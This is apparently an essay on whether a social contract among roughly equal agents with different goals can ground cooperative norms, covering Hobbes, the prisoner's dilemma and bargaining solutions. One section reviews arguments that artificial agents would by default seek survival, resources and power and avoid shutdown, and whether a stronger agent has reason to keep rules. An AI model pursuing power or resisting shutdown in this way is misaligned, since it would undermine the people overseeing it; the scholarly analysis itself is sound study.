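# Whether a social contract among roughly equal rational agents could ground cooperative norms across diverse goals

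## The argument from agreement to norms

Social contract theories in ethics and political philosophy hold that rules get their authority from agreement among the people who live under them. The idea goes back at least to the Greek philosophers Protagoras and Epicurus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*. Thomas Hobbes gave it its modern form in the seventeenth century, and Locke, Rousseau and Kant reworked it. John Rawls revived it in the twentieth century, after political philosophers had largely abandoned it.

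One branch of the family, contractarianism, is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested or goal-directed agents would agree to because each gains from them. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, so a firm or a state can be one. Norms are rules that each agent follows and expects the others to follow. If contractarians are right, agents who share no goal and care nothing for each other can still have reason to accept common norms, provided each does better under them than in conflict.

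### Glaucon's challenge

In Book 2 of Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon presents an early version of the argument because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. He asks whether justice is good in itself or is like exercise and medical treatment, which people put up with for their benefits. He then sets out what he takes to be the common opinion, though he insists that he does not share it. On this view, doing wrong is naturally good and suffering it is bad, but the harm of suffering wrong is greater than the gain from doing it. People who have experienced both, and who cannot do wrong without also suffering it, agree to prevent both, and they make laws and covenants as a result. Justice is a compromise between the best outcome, doing wrong without being punished, and the worst, suffering wrong without being able to retaliate.

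Glaucon thinks that a man strong enough to do without the compromise would be mad to agree to it. To show that the weak keep it only because they must, he tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike. Onlookers would privately think a man a fool for never using the ring, but they would praise him in front of each other for fear of being wronged themselves.

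The strong man has no reason to join the agreement. The man with the ring may well have joined, and may gain from the rules like everyone else, but he has no reason to follow them when nobody can see him. An answer to one problem does not necessarily answer the other.

Socrates replies that justice is a kind of mental health, so the unjust man harms himself whether or not he is caught. Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, objects that this changes the subject, because Socrates assumes that morality has a nobler origin than the one Glaucon described. Moehler, like contractarians in general, instead accepts the common opinion as a plausible account of morality and examines how much it can support.

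### Hobbes and the state of nature

Glaucon says little about life without the compromise. Hobbes says more in *Leviathan* (1651), where he describes what later writers call the state of nature, the condition of people who have no common power over them. He finds three causes of quarrel there. Competition sets people against each other over things they cannot both have. Glory, the wish to be valued, makes them fight over a smile or a difference of opinion. Diffidence, by which Hobbes means distrust, makes them attack for safety.

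Distrust is the cause of conflict that matters most if the parties may have any goals, since it requires neither greed nor vanity. Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, so the most reasonable protection is to strike first. Hobbes thinks this is true even of people who would happily live within modest bounds, because they will not last long if they only defend themselves while others grow by conquest. He counts as war any period in which people know one another to be willing to fight, even if no fighting occurs. Nobody farms or builds during such a period, because nobody can count on keeping the result, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". To readers who found this far-fetched, Hobbes pointed out that they locked their doors and chests at night even in a country with laws and armed officers.

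Hobbes's solution is a set of terms he calls "articles of peace". Each person should give up the right to take whatever he likes, and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. He should do so only when others are willing to do the same, because someone who disarms alone makes himself prey, which reason does not require. Hobbes also says that promises have almost no strength of their own and bind people through fear of the consequences of breaking them.

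In bargaining theory, Hobbes's war is a no-agreement point, meaning what each party can expect if no agreement is reached. It is worse for some parties than for others, and Hobbes describes a case in which it is tolerable. Kings have no common power above them and face each other like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies, but this does not cause the misery of the state of nature, because their subjects' industry continues. A party that can live well enough in a state of war has less reason to accept articles of peace.

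### Utility, the prisoner's dilemma and equilibrium

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and several have recast Hobbes's argument in these terms. They assign each outcome a utility, a number that represents how well it serves an agent's goals, whatever those goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries to capture how much an agent prefers one thing to another. For a landholder who cares only about a heron marsh, the untouched marsh might have a utility of 1 and the drained marsh 0. If she is indifferent between a half-drained marsh for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the untouched marsh and a 30 per cent chance of the drained one, the half-drained marsh has a utility of 0.7. This number doesn't measure pleasure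 or selfishness, and it can't be compared with a neighbour's 0.7.

The marsh-keeper has a neighbour who cares only about finishing a dictionary. Both need timber and food, and each can either raid the other's stores or leave them alone. The usual illustrative payoffs, given in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The marsh-keeper's payoff comes first in each cell.

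| | Lexicographer leaves her alone | Lexicographer raids |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh-keeper leaves him alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Marsh-keeper raids | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the marsh-keeper raids while the lexicographer leaves her alone, she gets 5, and if she holds back too, she gets 3. If he raids, she gets 1 by raiding and 0 by holding back. She therefore does better by raiding whatever he does. The same is true of him, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects in separate cells to confess against each other. "Cooperating" is the move that would be better for both if both made it (here, leaving the other alone), and "defecting" is the move that is better for each individually.

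A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual raiding is the only equilibrium in the table. Peace is not one, since either neighbour could move from 3 to 5 by breaking it.

The dilemma is useful for a question about diverse goals because it requires neither selfishness nor a comparison of one party's payoffs with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), agents who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not. The dilemma depends only on how each party ranks the four outcomes for itself, so the same table can represent one agent whose goal concerns a heron marsh and another whose goal concerns a dictionary.

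The dilemma covers trade as well as violence. The same encyclopedia entry describes Bill, who has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each can hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Then receiving a cap while keeping one's own is worth 4, a fair swap 3, no swap 1, and giving a cap away for nothing 0. This is the marsh-keeper's problem with slightly different numbers. Jan Narveson, a contractarian philosopher, gives two motives for accepting morality, that others can prey on us and that we can all gain by cooperating with them. Both situations can be prisoner's dilemmas.

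The prisoner's dilemma does not fit everything in Hobbes, though. His modest people attack only from distrust and do not want to exploit a peaceful neighbour. If the payoff for raiding a peaceful neighbour falls from 5 to 2, there are two equilibria, one in which both raid and one in which both hold back. Such people need only assurance about each other. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve, because the surer the marsh-keeper is that her neighbour will hold back, the more she expects to gain by raiding him.

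This is why a bare promise does not help. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who treated moral norms as remedies for such situations, imagined two soldiers manning mortars in a mountain pass. If both stay, they stop the enemy but are probably injured. If both run, the enemy captures them. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies. They could pledge to stay, but each would still do better by running. They need something that holds them in place as a chain to the mortar would, and she thought that a commitment to keeping promises, and to punishing people who break them, could do this. In the case of the two neighbours, a penalty of 3 on every raid would reduce the payoff for raiding a peaceful neighbour from 5 to 2, and for raiding a raider from 1 to minus 2. Holding back would then be better in both cases, so peace would be the equilibrium.

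### Contractarianism and contractualism

Contractualism, unlike the argument so far, requires the marsh-keeper to respect the lexicographer. It holds that moral rules are those people could justify to one another as free and equal, which presupposes respect for each party. It derives from Kant, whereas contractarianism derives from Hobbes. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the best known of recent ones, the test of a principle is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism connects this test with Kant's demand that we treat persons as ends and never as mere means. Writers have used the labels "contractualism" and "contractarianism" inconsistently, and Moehler blames this for much misdirected criticism.

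The contractarian version is attractive because it could give a wide range of agents reasons to be moral. It replaces the question "why be moral?" with "why be rational?", which troubles fewer people. The Hobbes scholar Gregory Kavka called the attempt to show that morality and prudence agree the Reconciliation Project. If this project succeeds, it gives reasons even to agents with no moral sense, whereas a contractualist argument has little to offer an agent that does not already care about justifying itself to others. Moehler thinks this matters for societies with what he calls deep moral diversity, where some members hold liberal moral views, others hold nonliberal ones, and some hold none.

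Gerald Gaus, who worked on how diverse societies can justify their rules, is among those who doubt that ordinary people can learn much from a contract between purely self-interested parties. Real people can often rely on trust, but parties who cannot may settle for clumsy second-best arrangements that trusting people would find silly. Agents who accept cooperative norms only because the alternative is worse may also accept very harsh ones. Hobbes concluded that people should hand over their right to judge their own disputes to a sovereign, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* points out that an argument of this type can legitimate totalitarian rule if its starting point is bad enough.

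Contractarians and contractualists differ most deeply over equality. In Moehler's account, contractarians consider every party's interests for instrumental reasons, since rules that one side imposed on the rest would not be stable among agents of roughly equal power. Contractualists consider the weaker party's claims because that party is owed respect, and they would continue to do so however weak it became. On Moehler's reasoning, a contractarian seems to have no grounds for considering those claims once the parties are no longer roughly equal in power.

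### Actual and hypothetical agreement

Hardly anyone has signed a social contract. Hobbes admitted that the state of nature had never been general over the whole world, and David Hume objected to theories based on a historical contract because our ancestors' consent does not bind us. Most contemporary theorists therefore appeal to a hypothetical agreement, one that suitably placed agents *would* make. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all.

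Dworkin is right if the contract is meant to bind as a promise does. But David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most complete modern contractarian theory, used the imagined bargain as a thought experiment to find out what practical rationality requires of agents who could gain by agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contemporary approaches to the social contract gives a general model of this reasoning, in which idealised choosers pick rules in a specified setting. Their choice gives real agents a reason to follow the rules insofar as the real agents can share the choosers' reasons. Idealisation can leave the choosers with reasons that real agents cannot share. If perfectly informed choosers had no religious beliefs, they would take no interest in freedom of religion, and their rules would be of little help to a society of believers who disagree.

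A hypothetical contract, then, has no force beyond the reasons each party has now. A promise is supposed to remain binding, within limits, when circumstances change, but a hypothetical agreement gives an agent no reason to comply once its situation has changed so much that it would no longer agree.

Some theorists stay closer to what people actually do. Moehler treats Hume's own position, which he calls conventionalism, as closely related to contractarianism. On this view, rules grow out of repeated dealings in which people find reciprocity useful, and in time people come to value the rules for their own sake. People have unequal influence over such conventions, so someone may be better off with them than with none and still have good reason to prefer different ones. Charles Mills and Carole Pateman went further and read the social contract as a historical agreement to set up and maintain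 white supremacy and male dominance. They meant this as a condemnation, but it also illustrates how an agreement can serve everyone who made it at the expense of people who had no part in it.

### The argument in five steps

With these distinctions in place, the contractarian argument runs as follows.

1. The parties have different goals, and none needs to care about another's.
2. For each party, conflict is worse by its own ranking than life under at least some common set of rules.
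3. The parties can settle on one such set.
4. Once they have settled, each has reason to keep the rules, even on occasions when breaking them would pay.
5. No party is strong enough to do better alone by taking what it wants from the rest.

If all five hold, each party has reason, from its own point of view, to accept and follow common norms.

The next section, "Premises that almost any goal can accept", examines the claims about different goals and the losses from conflict. "How the terms are bargained" covers how the parties settle on one set of rules. This is difficult because there may be many agreements that every party prefers to its no-agreement point (together called the bargaining range), and the parties will rank them differently. "Keeping the agreement without an enforcer" returns to the man with the ring and includes Gauthier's theory of why rational agents would comply. "Enforced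 contracts and how artificial agents use them" considers what changes when something outside the parties makes them comply.

The condition on strength, which philosophers call rough equality, is that no party can safely take what it wants from the others. It comes last in the list, but the earlier steps depend on it. Suppose the marsh-keeper acquires walls and weapons, so that she can raid her neighbour whenever she likes and he can never raid her. She now gets 5 without an agreement and still only 3 from peace, so the bargaining range is empty unless the lexicographer can add something to the offer. "What changes when one party is stronger" covers this case, and the two sections after it consider whether such an agent might still have reason to follow the rules, either because of its long-run interest or because it is uncertain whether it really is the strongest. "Whether the rules bind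 an agent that gains nothing from them" discusses Glaucon's strong man, who has no such reasons left.

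## Premises that almost any goal can accept

To persuade parties with different goals, contractarians have to reason from premises that each party can accept whatever its goal. Some of their premises concern how an agent's preferences fit together. These are compatible with nearly any goal, but they don't imply any rules. Contractarians can derive rules from premises about what helps with nearly any goal, such as staying alive and keeping one's supplies, but these premises don't fit every goal.

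### What rationality requires

The marsh-keeper's 0.7 for a half-drained marsh came from her preferences over gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions, known as axioms.

1. Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
2. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C (transitivity).
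3. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity).
4. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place (independence).

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were picking the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

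None of the axioms mentions what the outcomes are. A developer who wants the marsh drained meets them just as well as the marsh-keeper does, with the 1 and the 0 swapped. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that, for any two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many sets of desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others the second. So the axioms alone cannot show that an agent should prefer peace to war.

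The axioms exclude some agents. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, recalls that rats starved of both food and sex preferred sex to exploration, exploration to food, and food to sex. An agent with circular preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with. Some theorists think such losses will weed out agents that violate the axioms, although Tarsney is sceptical. Continuity excludes a pilgrim who would not accept even a tiny risk to a shrine for any amount of comfort. She can still make agreements, but no single utility scale describes her preferences, so bargaining theories that rely on one do not apply.

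Moehler and others think that people who disagree about everything else can still be expected to share basic standards of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the robustness position, because a contract built on those standards would still work if people were less virtuous than hoped.

### What most goals have in common

Hobbes supplied the missing content by appealing, in Moehler's summary, to people's desire for self-preservation and "commodious living". A contractarian who wants to include agents of any kind needs the more general claim that survival, resources and security serve most goals. For example, someone who wants to preserve a marsh has to stay alive to look after it, and a lexicographer also needs paper to write a dictionary. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that this claim resembles Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things a rational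 person wants whatever else he wants.

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have argued over whether agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom proposed that they would, and that these means include survival and resources. Others have inferred that artificial agents will seek power by default.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't always pursue what would help them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Contractarians need not assume that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them, or make the still stronger assumption that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering everyone else. They need only assume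 that survival, resources and security are useful, so that losing them in a conflict would set back an agent's goals. They should even hope that the strongest assumption is false, since parties who all wanted total control would have little to offer one another.

Tarsney and Gallow tested the claim about usefulness by imagining an agent with randomly chosen goals, and they reached different results. Tarsney compares positions by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that the agent could still bring about. If one position allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival meets this condition because a dead agent can do nothing, and a living one can usually get the same result by sitting still. Information also meets it because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney is less sure about resources, because the assumption that they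 help with every end requires some idealisation.

Gallow finds that in a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer the act that ends its life as the one that saves it. He also gives examples of goals for which supposedly universal means, such as gathering resources or improving one's own mind, are useless. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time on either.

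The two results differ largely because Tarsney and Gallow describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same outcomes. Gallow allows the agent to care about any difference between them, and a random agent is as likely to dislike the difference as to like it. Thorstad raises a related problem for a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They modelled an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states, and proved that keeping options open tends to be the best choice for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most agents in the model avoid it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. By Turner's reasoning, most agents should now go to Dreamland. If that seems absurd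 because a thousand ways of counting sheep are not really a thousand options, then the number of states was weak evidence about shutdown too.

Gallow does find that even agents with random desires lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving their own desires, and having more choices later. He warns that none of these tendencies amounts to seeking survival or power. Still, war leaves much to chance and gives the loser few choices afterwards, so the first and third tendencies give contractarians modest support. The tendency to preserve desires would also help them, because a partner whose goals may change is harder to rely on. But Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

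Contractarians have a better reply: the parties to an agreement are not a random sample of agents, because they have to survive long enough to make one. Armstrong finds it hard to see how an agent that wants to be less efficient could have become intelligent in the first place, and much the same is true of agents that do not care whether they survive. The premise is therefore probably true of most agents that anyone will need to bargain with, although rationality does not require it.

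### A safe share or a gamble

Agents that all want resources may still disagree about whether to fight for them. Suppose that the marsh-keeper and the lexicographer both claim a valley, and that she can either accept a guaranteed 30 per cent of it or fight for a 50 per cent chance of the whole, getting nothing if she loses. Let *x* be her share, from 0 to 1. The table gives her expected utility under four different goals.

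| Utility of a share *x* | Safe 30 per cent | Fight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.3 | 0.5 | Fights |
| √*x* | 0.548 | 0.5 | Agrees |
| 1 if she gets at least 20 per cent, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Agrees |
| 1 if she gets at least 60 per cent, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Fights |

All four versions of her satisfy the axioms, want land and have the same chance of winning. The first values every acre equally, as a paperclip collector might value every paperclip. The second cares most about the first few acres, perhaps because they hold most of the herons' nests. If she values land by the square root of her share, she values a safe 25 per cent as much as a 50 per cent chance of winning all of it, so she would accept any safe share above 25 per cent. The first would refuse anything below 50 per cent. Whether she accepts a share between the two depends on her goal, and neither choice is a mistake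 in reasoning.

The damage from fighting matters too. If both neighbours value every acre equally and each has an even chance of winning, an equal split is worth as much to them as a war, so neither gains by agreeing to it. If the war would ruin a fifth of the valley, each can expect only 40 per cent of the valley from fighting, and both gain from any split that gives each more than that. If instead both have square-root utilities, both gain from any split that gives each more than 25 per cent, even when war destroys nothing.

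Tarsney draws a similar contrast between agents that are "easy to please", which mostly want protection from a few terrible outcomes, and agents that are "hard to please", which want a chance at the few outcomes they think excellent. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects or seeking it would mean giving up too much. In a world of many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous, he thinks the general usefulness of power predicts much less about what an agent will do.

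### From useful things to rules

Hobbes's laws of nature show how a premise about survival can lead to a detailed code. *Leviathan* lists nineteen of these laws, which he defines as general rules, found by reason, that forbid a man to do what is destructive of his life. The basic one is to seek peace where there is hope of it, and most of the rest remove some cause of quarrel. People should keep their covenants and accommodate others, and a man who clings to things that he does not need but others do may be cast out as a nuisance. They should show nobody contempt, because most men would rather risk their lives than go unrevenged. They should share what cannot be divided or else assign it by lot, and Hobbes counts first possession as a kind of lot. They should take disputes to an arbitrator, and nobody should judge his own case. Hobbes thought that these rules were properly called theorems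 about what preserves people, and that they became laws only when someone with authority commanded them.

Gauthier starts by assuming that the parties take no interest in one another's interests, which he calls mutual unconcern and economists call non-tuism. This assumption is weaker than egoism. For example, a mother buying bread for her children is a non-tuist if she ignores the baker's interests. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, concedes that people are not entirely self-interested and asks why a theory should begin with a falsehood.

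One of Gauthier's answers is that people who care about others can be exploited through their affections, and that rules that would suit them even without those affections protect them from this. Another, which Morris reports from conversation, is that affection would lead to double counting. If Annabel treats Charles's gains as her own, his interests affect the bargain once through him and again through her. Gauthier does not conclude that the resulting rules bind only people indifferent to each other. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended a similar assumption on the practical ground that a few self-seekers are enough to make everyone else behave selfishly, so institutions should be able to restrain such people even if they are rare.

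Gauthier starts from mutual unconcern and derives a ban on improving one's own position by worsening someone else's. This rules out raiding and gives each party a secure hold on its body and what it produces. He then argues that rational parties would keep fair agreements. He also proposes a principle for dividing the gains from cooperation, which the next section covers with the other bargaining solutions.

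Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) requires less agreement than this. People who share a fuller morality can keep living by it. They need minimal morality only where their moral views conflict or some of them have none, and it applies only if they share an overarching goal, such as peaceful long-term cooperation. Moehler proposes that each party to a conflict should get at least a minimum standard of living, if resources allow, and that bargaining power should settle the rest. The minimum fits the instrumental premise because someone who cannot survive on the terms of a peace has little reason to keep it.

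The three theories lead to much the same short list of norms: the parties do not attack each other, they keep their promises, they leave each other's possessions alone, and they settle disputes by an agreed procedure. The marsh-keeper can want all this for the sake of her herons, and the lexicographer for the sake of his dictionary. A later section considers the economist Robin Hanson's related view that sharing laws with artificial agents matters more than sharing values with them.

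The list still leaves much undecided. Both neighbours may want secure possession but disagree about who owns the river. Rawls observed that social contract theorists usually standardise the parties' interests to get a single answer. Gaus objects that this removes the disagreement that made a contract necessary. He argues that parties as varied as real people would find several contracts acceptable.

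Gaus and Ryan Muldoon, another theorist of diverse societies, also see an advantage in variety. A single point of view may not contain all the information needed to find good rules, so people who see a problem differently can divide the search. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is reason to expect them to do better than a group of standardised choosers at finding contracts that promote liberty, equality and welfare together. This helps a society whose members already care about those values. The marsh-keeper and the lexicographer share no measure of a good contract, so variety may give them more proposals without making it easier to choose one.

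### Goals that fall outside

Spite can defeat the argument, but only if it is strong. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier table are cartloads of timber, so that each neighbour has 3 in peace and 1 in war. A marsh-keeper who resents her neighbour's timber half as strongly as she wants her own values peace at 1.5 (3 minus 1.5) and war at 0.5 (1 minus 0.5), so she still prefers peace. If she resents his timber twice as strongly as she wants her own, she values peace at minus 3 and war at minus 1, so she prefers war even though it leaves them both with less timber.

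A marsh-keeper who cares only about having more than her neighbour is indifferent between 3 each and 1 each. She might still accept a peace that gave her 4 and him 2, and he might agree to it if all he wants is timber. But if he also cares only about being ahead, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no agreement is better for both than war. Kavka called someone who wants more than others an "Inequality Glutton". Morris suspects that other people would not gain by cooperating with such gluttons, and that the gluttons would have to give up their concern with rank to become attractive partners.

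An agent that is indifferent to its own survival can still have reason to avoid war, as long as war threatens something else it values. For example, a lexicographer who would happily die once his dictionary was in print still does not want anyone to burn the printing house. The only agents without such a reason are those that lose nothing by conflict, such as one that wants only to destroy itself, or one that will have finished its task before any retaliation could reach it.

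### Rights without a bargain

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find an argument that even these agents would have to accept. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he claims that any agent that acts for a purpose must respect the freedom and well-being of all other such agents or contradict itself. His argument doesn't depend on a bargain or a threat of war. The main steps, as Kornai sets them out, are roughly as follows.

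1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own standard.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I have a claim right to them, meaning a right that others have a duty to respect.
6. Every other purposive agent has a claim right to its own freedom and well-being.

The early steps resemble the premise about useful things, except that Gewirth thinks freedom and well-being are necessary for action, not just helpful. The disputed step is the one from needing them to having a right to them that other agents must respect. Gewirth reasons that an agent that denied having this right would have to accept that others may take away what it needs to act, and no agent can consistently accept that. Because the agent claims the right only on the ground that it is an agent with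 purposes, he concludes that it must grant the same right to any other agent with purposes.

The last inference is reasonable if the agent already has a claim right, since the same ground should support the same conclusion for everyone. But the earlier step, from her needs to that right, doesn't follow. The marsh-keeper needs her neighbour to leave her stream alone, so she has reason to want him to, and to stop him if he doesn't. That doesn't give him a duty to leave it alone. Her need gives him a reason only if he cares about her needs or has something to gain by respecting them, and Gewirth cannot assume either. She can refuse to put up with his interference without thinking that he wrongs her, much as a chess player tries to stop her opponent from winning without thinking that he ought to lose. When she generalises, she only has to grant that he too has reason to protect what he needs,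 and she can believe that while still diverting his stream. Bernard Williams made an objection of this kind in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone has a right to do whatever he thinks will preserve his life, but this right is only a liberty, so nobody else has a duty to let him exercise it. People can all grant each other this right and still be at war. Hobbes needed agreement on the articles of peace to create duties. Gewirth's argument includes no such agreement, so it leaves people in the same position.

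Philosophers have disagreed sharply about Gewirth's argument. Kai Nielsen wrote that its central thesis "just has to be wrong" and that the task was to find the mistake. E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth turned wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai replies that he hopes to show exactly this, because then more competent machines would behave better. He proposes to turn the argument into a formally verified proof and use it to bind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as artificial agents that act and reason at least as well as humans do. He wants cruelty to be as impossible for a machine as squaring the circle with ruler and compass. He asks for fewer than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, which he thinks only mathematics could achieve. The approach would have the advantage of working whatever the machine's goals were.

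Kornai acknowledges several difficulties. Gewirth's argument takes 380 pages, and even a skeleton version takes 60, all in ordinary language that someone would have to translate into formal logic. A machine might not recognise humans as purposive agents, or it might be a loose coalition with no single "I" to which the argument could apply. It might also understand the proof and carry on regardless, as people often do when they contradict themselves.

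That last possibility undermines the comparison with geometry. Nobody can square the circle, even if they reject the proof, but a machine that ignored Gewirth's conclusion would only be inconsistent and could still do harm. Kornai responds by looking for a second theorem, which would show that agents that respect others' rights are fitter than those that don't and can therefore restrain them. He has not proved it, and even if he did, stronger machines would restrain the unpersuaded one, not Gewirth's logic.

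## How the terms are bargained

Two neighbours who would both gain from peace can still disagree about its terms, because each prefers the rules that suit them best. Rawls avoided this problem by having his parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own abilities or interests. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, points out that such parties have no basis for bargaining. They all reason alike, so any one could choose for the rest. Gauthier's own parties know who they are and what they want, and each has to allow for what the others will do. He gives the example of Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, while Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there.

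### The feasible set and the no-agreement point

In 1950, John Nash described bargaining problems using two elements: the feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities the parties could reach together, and the no-agreement point. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for any such problem.

Suppose the marsh-keeper and the lexicographer are drawing up rules for their valley. His needs are modest, so even his favourite rules bring him only 50 on his utility scale, while hers bring her 100 on her own. Her utility can rise from 0 to 50 without lowering his, but each further point she gains lowers his by one. With her utility written first, the frontier, or outer edge of the feasible set, runs flat from (0, 50) to (50, 50) and then straight down to (100, 0). They can also toss a coin between two sets of rules, which gives each of them the average of what the two sets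 would bring that person. If they fail to agree, they fight an even war in which both lose everything, so the no-agreement point is (0, 0).

Almost every point in the set is better for both of them than war, so wanting an agreement is not enough to determine which one they choose.

### Three solutions

Let *x* be her utility and *y* his, and let (*a*, *b*) be their utilities if they reach no agreement. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*). Here that is (50, 50), which gives a product of 2,500, compared with 2,400 at (60, 40). Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies his four axioms.

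1. No other feasible agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other (efficiency, also called Pareto-optimality).
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally (symmetry).
3. Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change which agreement the rule picks (scale invariance).
4. If some options disappear but the old agreement is still available, the parties keep it (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

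Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms in 1975 and replaced independence. Their solution depends on the most that each party could hope for. Let *A* be the highest utility she could have while he still gets at least *b*, and let *B* be the highest he could have while she still gets at least *a*. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which each party gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain:

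(*x* − *a*) / (*A* − *a*) = (*y* − *b*) / (*B* − *b*)

In the valley *A* is 100 and *B* is 50, so her gain has to be twice his, and they settle at about (66.7, 33.3).

To see why the two rules differ, suppose the lexicographer's needs were not modest and the frontier ran straight from (0, 100) to (100, 0). Both rules would then give (50, 50). Removing every option that gives him more than 50 restores the original valley. Nash's rule still gives (50, 50), because the two have lost only options they would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives him less, because the most he could hope for has halved while hers has stayed the same.

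Independence has an awkward consequence, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a different problem has a frontier that runs from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). Nash's rule gives (75, 75). An invention then expands the frontier, which now runs from (0, 100) to (100, 70) before dropping straight to (100, 0). Whatever she gets, he could now have at least as much as before, yet Nash's rule gives (100, 70), so his utility falls from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity, which forbids this. If one party could get at least as much as before at every level of the other's utility, and the other's maximum is unchanged, the first party must not end up with less. Their rule gives each neighbour about 76.9 on the new frontier.

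The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain, *x* − *a* = *y* − *b*, and makes that gain as large as possible. It meets a still stronger form of monotonicity, since adding options never hurts either party. But it can pass up gains that would hurt no one. If the lexicographer could never get more than 30, it would give (30, 30), even though the other party could have had 70 while he still got 30.

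The egalitarian solution also requires comparing one party's utility with the other's, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not. Suppose he doubles the numbers on his scale, so that his old 50 becomes 100. Only the unit has changed, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same agreements as before. But the egalitarian solution now gives her about 66.7 and him about 33.3 on his old scale, instead of 50 each. To use it, the neighbours would first have to agree on how many herons a given amount of progress on a dictionary is worth, and parties with nothing in common have no obvious way to do that.

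The no-agreement point matters as much as the rule. Suppose the marsh-keeper again has walls from which she can raid him safely. War would then leave her with 40 and him with nothing.

| No-agreement point | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| (40, 0) | (70, 30) | (70, 30) | (72.7, 27.3) |

Her walls are worth 20 to her under the Nash and egalitarian rules, even though nobody raids once they agree. They are worth only about 6 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because they raise her starting point but also reduce the most she can gain by agreeing from 100 to 60.

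### Gauthier's relative concessions

Gauthier based *Morals by Agreement* on a rule he called minimax relative concession. Each party first claims the most it could get, then gives something up. Its relative concession is what it gives up as a fraction of the whole gain it claimed. The parties settle where the largest relative concession is as small as possible. At (50, 50) the marsh-keeper gives up half of her claim and the lexicographer gives up none of his. At (66.7, 33.3) each gives up a third, and any other agreement would make one of them give up more. With two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to its *Contractarianism* entry, the rule rests on the idea that a party that wants an agreement will accept a concession that is reasonable compared with everyone else's.

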